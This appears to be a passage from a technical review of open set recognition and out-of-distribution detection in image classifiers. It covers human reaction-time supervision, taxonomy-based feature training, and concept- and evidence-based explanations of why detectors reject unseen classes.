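In *Measuring Human Perception to Improve Open Set Recognition*, Huang, Prijatelj and colleagues (2022) used human behaviour as extra training information. They showed people five pictures of one class and asked them to find the first picture of that class in a second row. They measured average reaction times for 12,428 training images, and a longer time suggested that the image was harder to recognise.

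The network had five classifiers at different depths, and an image could leave at the first one that was confident enough. Huang and colleagues divided the reaction times into five equal groups and added a penalty to the loss:

$$L_E = \lvert \text{target exit} - \text{actual exit} \rvert$$

The penalty is meant to make images that people recognised quickly exit at the first classifier, and those they recognised most slowly exit at the fifth. With 293 known and 42 unseen ImageNet classes, it raised the share of unseen images rejected from 21% to 54%, and the share of known images labelled correctly from 27% to 36%.

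With an earlier way of using reaction times in the loss, the network rejected only 24% of unseen images, so the benefit depends heavily on how the loss uses reaction times. A control with shuffled reaction times would show whether the human data matter or whether spreading images over the five exits is enough. The reaction times also provide little information about similarity in meaning. They differed widely between images but hardly at all between pairs of classes, so they did not show which classes people found alike.

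Huang and colleagues also tested CAC on these classes. It rejected 95% of unseen images but labelled only 0.05% of known images correctly. The other seven existing methods they tested labelled fewer than 2% of known images correctly, and they tuned none of them heavily for the small training set, so this result is only weak evidence against CAC in particular.

### Should features follow a taxonomy?

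One way to try to make distance track meaning is to teach the network a taxonomy. Lang and colleagues did this with their bird and insect photographs by adding classifiers for genus, family and order to the usual species classifier. They trained the network to reduce the sum of the classifiers' losses, which encourages related species to share features.

They also tried the opposite, which they call hierarchy-adversarial learning. Its loss is

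$$L = L_{\text{species}} - \lambda \left(L_{\text{genus}} + L_{\text{family}} + \dots\right)$$

The extra classifiers are still trained to predict the broader groups, but the rest of the network is trained to make them fail while keeping the species distinguishable. The table shows the AUROC for unseen species one step from a known species, in the same genus. Each score uses five networks.

| Score | Birds: species labels only | Birds: taxonomy encouraged | Birds: taxonomy suppressed | Insects: species labels only | Insects: taxonomy encouraged | Insects: taxonomy suppressed |
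|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.701 | 0.711 | 0.727 | 0.780 | 0.792 | 0.795 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.641 | 0.656 | 0.678 | 0.726 | 0.740 | 0.764 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.670 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.737 | 0.720 |

Suppressing the taxonomy gave the best results for the first two scores, and nearest-neighbour distance improved the most. Encouraging the taxonomy also helped these scores a little, so less taxonomic structure cannot be the only reason for the improvement. Ensemble disagreement performed worse in both cases.

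Measurements of the features support Lang and colleagues' explanation. When training suppressed the taxonomy, the means of unseen bird species moved away from those of known species in the same genus, and detection of distant unseen species got worse. When training encouraged the taxonomy, the means of unseen and known species in the same genus moved closer together, those of more distant relatives moved further apart, and detection of distant unseen species could improve.

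Even for close relatives, suppression helps only up to a point. As Lang and colleagues increased $\lambda$, detection at first improved while accuracy on known species fell, and then detection declined too. When no unseen species are available for testing, they recommend a value small enough to leave accuracy on known species unchanged.

Miller and colleagues had hoped that more meaningful features would make unseen classes easier to distinguish. The results for birds and insects suggest that this holds mainly for classes far from the known ones. Features that match a taxonomy help a biologist work out what kind of bird a new warbler is, but detecting that the species is new requires a gap between its features and those of its closest relatives.

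## Can a rejection be explained by named concepts?

A distance measures how far an image is from a known class, but not which of its traits differ. A raccoon and a wolf could be equally far from the mean for dogs, one because of its tail and the other because of its build. Splitting the score into contributions from single features, as work on the familiarity hypothesis did with logits, still doesn't identify the tail or the build as the reason, because the features have no names.

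Some researchers try to explain rejections using concepts that people understand, such as "fur" or "four legs". Such an explanation is wrong if the decision doesn't depend on the concept's score, or if the score doesn't measure the concept it is named after.

### Concepts that reproduce a detector's decisions

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, explain existing detectors without changing them. In their method, a concept is a direction in the feature space of one of the network's layers:

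1. Start with 100 directions. For each patch of an image, multiply the patch's feature vector by each direction to get the concept scores.
2. Train a small network to rebuild the original features from these scores alone.
3. Pass the rebuilt features through the rest of the classifier and compute the detector's score from them.
4. Adjust the directions until the labels and detector scores match the original ones, and until accepted and rejected images have clearly different concept scores.
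5. Look at the patches that score highest in each direction, and name the direction after what they have in common.

The test of whether the concepts account for the detector is called detection completeness:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{AUROC with rebuilt features} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC with original features} - 0.5}$$

If the AUROC is 0.90 with the original features and 0.86 with the rebuilt ones, the completeness is 0.36/0.40 = 0.9.

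Choi and colleagues used a classifier for 50 kinds of animal, with photographs from the Places dataset as outliers. The table compares concepts learned only to reproduce the classifier's labels with concepts learned by the full method. The energy score combines all the logits into one number.

| Detector | Completeness, concepts for labels only | Completeness, full method |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax | 0.774 | 0.960 |
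| Energy | 0.671 | 0.943 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.715 | 0.961 |

The concepts in the first column preserved nearly all of the classifier's accuracy, so concepts that explain a label well can still explain a rejection poorly.

Choi and colleagues ranked the concepts by how much completeness falls, on average, when each one is removed from various subsets of concepts. For images labelled "collie", the most important were "furry dog skin" and "oval dog face". The energy detector wrongly accepted one Places photograph as a collie because the photograph, which did show such fur, scored as high on "furry dog skin" as real collies do. For dolphins, one of the two most important concepts was "wavy surface of the sea". A detector that relies on waves might reject a dolphin in a pool.

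### Does the concept cause the decision?

High completeness shows that the 100 scores together contain almost everything the detector needs, but not that any one of them causes a rejection. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that, for a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no decision, the original version of the completeness score depends only on how often each decision occurs with and without the concept. Suppose half of all images show fur, and a detector accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Fur predicts the decision 90% of the time. That figure would be the same if the detector responded to grass and the furry animals happened to be standing on it.

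A set of concepts can be very complete and still make no sense to people, as *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced the completeness score, warns. Choi and colleagues found a related trade-off. When they pushed the scores of accepted and rejected images further apart, fewer patches clearly matched each concept, which made the concepts harder to name. They did not test whether the explanations helped people.

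A causal test would change one concept and observe the decision. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) studies such interventions in concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts such as "stripes" and then use them to predict a label. An expert corrects a mistaken concept, which may change the label. Many recent models also let other information bypass the named concepts. In these models, accuracy on noisy photographs was well below accuracy on clean ones even after every concept was corrected, because the noise still affected the label through this other information. These photographs showed known classes, so the experiment doesn't cover unseen ones.

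Choi and colleagues' ranking is not a test of this kind because it measures how much information is lost without a concept, and a second concept that often occurs with the first can make up for that loss.

### The horse and the cat

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the Unknown*, build the concepts into the system itself. Their system, IPOW, performs open-world object detection. It draws boxes around the objects in a photograph, labels the known ones, marks the others as "unknown", and can learn new classes once people have labelled them. It splits the feature vector of each box into three parts:

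| Part | Where the concepts come from | What the system uses them for |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | A language model names one attribute that separates each pair of known classes | Choosing a known label |
| Shared | A language model lists attributes that pairs of known classes have in common; training adds others without names | Finding unknown objects and checking known labels |
| Background | The main directions in which the features of background regions vary | Telling objects from background |

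Lv and colleagues illustrate the problem with a system that knows only people and cats. The number of legs is enough to separate these two classes, so the discriminative part may record little else. A horse has four legs, so the system labels it a cat.

Their remedy is to check the shared concepts. A cat should activate every shared concept that belongs to cats, while an unknown object should activate only some of them. If $p_j$ is the classifier's probability for class $j$, and $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the activations of that class's shared concepts, the corrected score is

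$$s_j = p_j \, (c_1 c_2 \cdots c_n)^{0.8/n}$$

Suppose the system also knows dogs, and that cats and dogs share three concepts: four legs, fur and paws. A cat activates all three at 0.9, while a horse activates the first two at 0.9 and paws at 0.05. If the classifier gives both animals a 0.95 probability of being a cat, the corrected score is 0.87 for the cat and 0.40 for the horse. The "unknown" score is the strongest signal that the box contains an object, multiplied by one minus the highest corrected score. If that signal is 0.9 for both animals, the "unknown" score is 0.11 for the cat and 0.54 for the horse, so the horse now counts as unknown.

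The correction would make little difference in the original example. People and cats share attributes such as eyes and ears, but horses have those too. The check needs a known class that shares an attribute with cats that horses lack.

The horse is also only an illustration, since *Hyp-OW* (2023) lists cats, dogs, horses and cows as known from the start in both of the everyday-photograph benchmarks that Lv and colleagues used. These lists are also hard to reconcile with Lv and colleagues' example of a cow that an earlier system mistook for a dog and that IPOW correctly marked as unknown.

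The measured results come from a benchmark with 20 known classes and 60 unseen ones. The table shows the results as the parts of the system are added one at a time.

| System | Unseen objects found | Unseen objects given a known label |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.8% | 6,765 |
| With extra candidate boxes | 25.9% | 8,029 |
| With discriminative concepts | 23.3% | 6,778 |
| With shared concepts | 45.4% | 6,264 |
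| With background concepts | 50.4% | 6,264 |
| With the check for partial activation | 50.1% | 3,648 |

Shared concepts contributed most to finding unseen objects, and the check for partial activation cut false acceptances by 42%. The best earlier system, CROWD, found 42.9% of unseen objects and labeled 3,823 as known classes, so IPOW's lead is much larger in finding unseen objects than in avoiding false labels. On aerial photographs, with ten known and ten unseen classes, IPOW raised the share of unseen objects found from 2.8% to 19.9%.

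On a second benchmark, where no unseen class belongs to the same broad category as a known one, IPOW found only 34.7% of unseen objects, compared with CROWD's 30.4%. Lv and colleagues attribute the low figure to fewer shared concepts carrying over to the unseen classes. But relatedness also helps systems without named concepts. In *Hyp-OW*'s tests, an earlier system called PROB found 17.6% of unseen objects when no category contained both known and unseen classes, and 29.4% when most did. *USD* (2023) describes this as a possible leak of information in the mixed benchmark. In classification, unseen classes that are close to known ones are usually harder to reject. Object detectors must also determine whether a box contains an object, and familiar attributes help with that.

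IPOW calculates its labels from its concepts, so they are more clearly a cause of its decisions than Choi and colleagues' concepts are. It is less certain that IPOW's concepts measure what their names suggest, because in training the system learns which attributes each class has, not which are visible in each photograph. A cat counts as four-legged even when a sofa hides its legs, so the "four legs" concept could come to respond to fur or ears. Lv and colleagues switched whole groups of concepts on and off, but not "four legs" alone. A third of the shared concepts and all of the background ones are unnamed, so some detections of unknown objects have no explanation in words.

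### Enough evidence for the predicted class?

Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, explain rejections without concepts. Their method, EGUR-A, asks whether the class that the classifier predicts has enough evidence to accept the image. The evidence is of two kinds. Local evidence concerns the predicted class and consists of four checks on the image's feature vector:

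1. It is close enough to training images of the class, by a limit set for that class.
2. It is clearly closer to them than to images of any other class.
3. Most of its nearest neighbours belong to the class.
4. It is clearly closer to the class mean than to any other class mean.

Each check gives a strength from 0 to 1, and the local risk is 1 minus the lowest strength. If the strengths are 0.8, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6, the risk is 0.9. Using their average instead would give a risk of only 0.45, because the three good results would offset a serious failure.

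Global evidence is the residual, which measures how far a feature vector departs from the main directions of the known data. PRISM and ViM also use it. EGUR-A adds the two risks with weights $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$, and rejects the image if the total is too high. It chooses $\alpha$ using known images only. Chen and colleagues justify part of the rule for choosing $\alpha$ by results on aircraft, but the rule also picked the best of five weights for cars, which they had not used to design the rule.

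The tests of EGUR-A used DINOv2 features and focused on unseen images to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 0.9. Better features do not remove these confident mistakes. On aircraft, replacing ResNet-50 with DINOv2 raised the share of known images that were correctly labelled and accepted from 10% to 50%, but also raised the share of confident mistakes that a softmax threshold accepted from 48% to 87%. The next table shows the share of these high-confidence unseen images that each method accepted, with thresholds set so that each method rejects the same number of known images.

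| Known classes | Known images rejected | Top softmax | ViM | EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 birds | 41.1% | 26.1% | 24.6% | 19.8% |
| 50 aircraft | 69.8% | 32.6% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| 500 ImageNet classes | 23.8% | 84.7% | 36.0% | 33.6% |

EGUR-A accepted the fewest in all three tests, but it also rejected 70% of the known aircraft. Its advantage is limited to confident mistakes. Over all unseen images, the top softmax probability accepted fewer birds than EGUR-A (9.7% against 11.6%), and ViM accepted fewer aircraft and ImageNet images. On ImageNet, a simple mixture of softmax confidence and the residual accepted 32.3% of the high-confidence images, slightly fewer than EGUR-A.

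The checks determine the decision by definition, so a user can see which one failed. But a failed check only describes a position in feature space. It can show that a bird's features are too far from those of known nighthawks, but not that its wings have the wrong pattern. For the ImageNet classes, 80% of the weight in EGUR-A was on the residual, which is not specific to any class.

### Describing a new class with old concepts

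A concept learned from known classes can describe a new class if it also applies to that class. For example, bill shape, one of the attributes used to grade bird classes in the Semantic Shift Benchmark, applies to any bird. A system trained on people, cats and dogs can describe a horse as having four legs and fur but no paws. But it has no concept for hooves, because none of its known classes has them.

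In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) measured how well concepts learned from known classes fit outliers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the output of a layer as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. The language model GPT-5.5 named each entry based on the known-class images that activated it most, then judged whether the most active concepts fitted each of 200 images from known classes and 200 outliers from other classes. The concepts fitted the outliers less well, especially in later layers. Karmacharya and colleagues caution that a mismatch in a later layer may result from differences that arose earlier. Their detector measures the cosine similarity between an image's list and the mean list for the predicted class, without using the concept names. On the hard ImageNet classes, its AUROC with a vision transformer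 was 0.726, the same as that of relative Mahalanobis distance.

Some new classes may have no stable description. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) gave ImageNet classifiers two kinds of images that aren't ImageNet classes, photographs of rangoli, a South Asian art of floral and geometric patterns, and images taken through microscopes. The networks assigned the images in each group to many unrelated labels, and their internal activations varied much more from image to image than they did for cats, dogs or cars. If rangoli images don't activate a consistent set of concepts, a list of active concepts will describe each image differently.

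A rejection can also be explained with examples instead of named concepts. The method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) retrieves the training images nearest to a new image, from both the predicted class and other classes. For example, someone who compares a raccoon classified as a dog with the most similar dog images can notice its ringed tail, even if the network has no feature for it.
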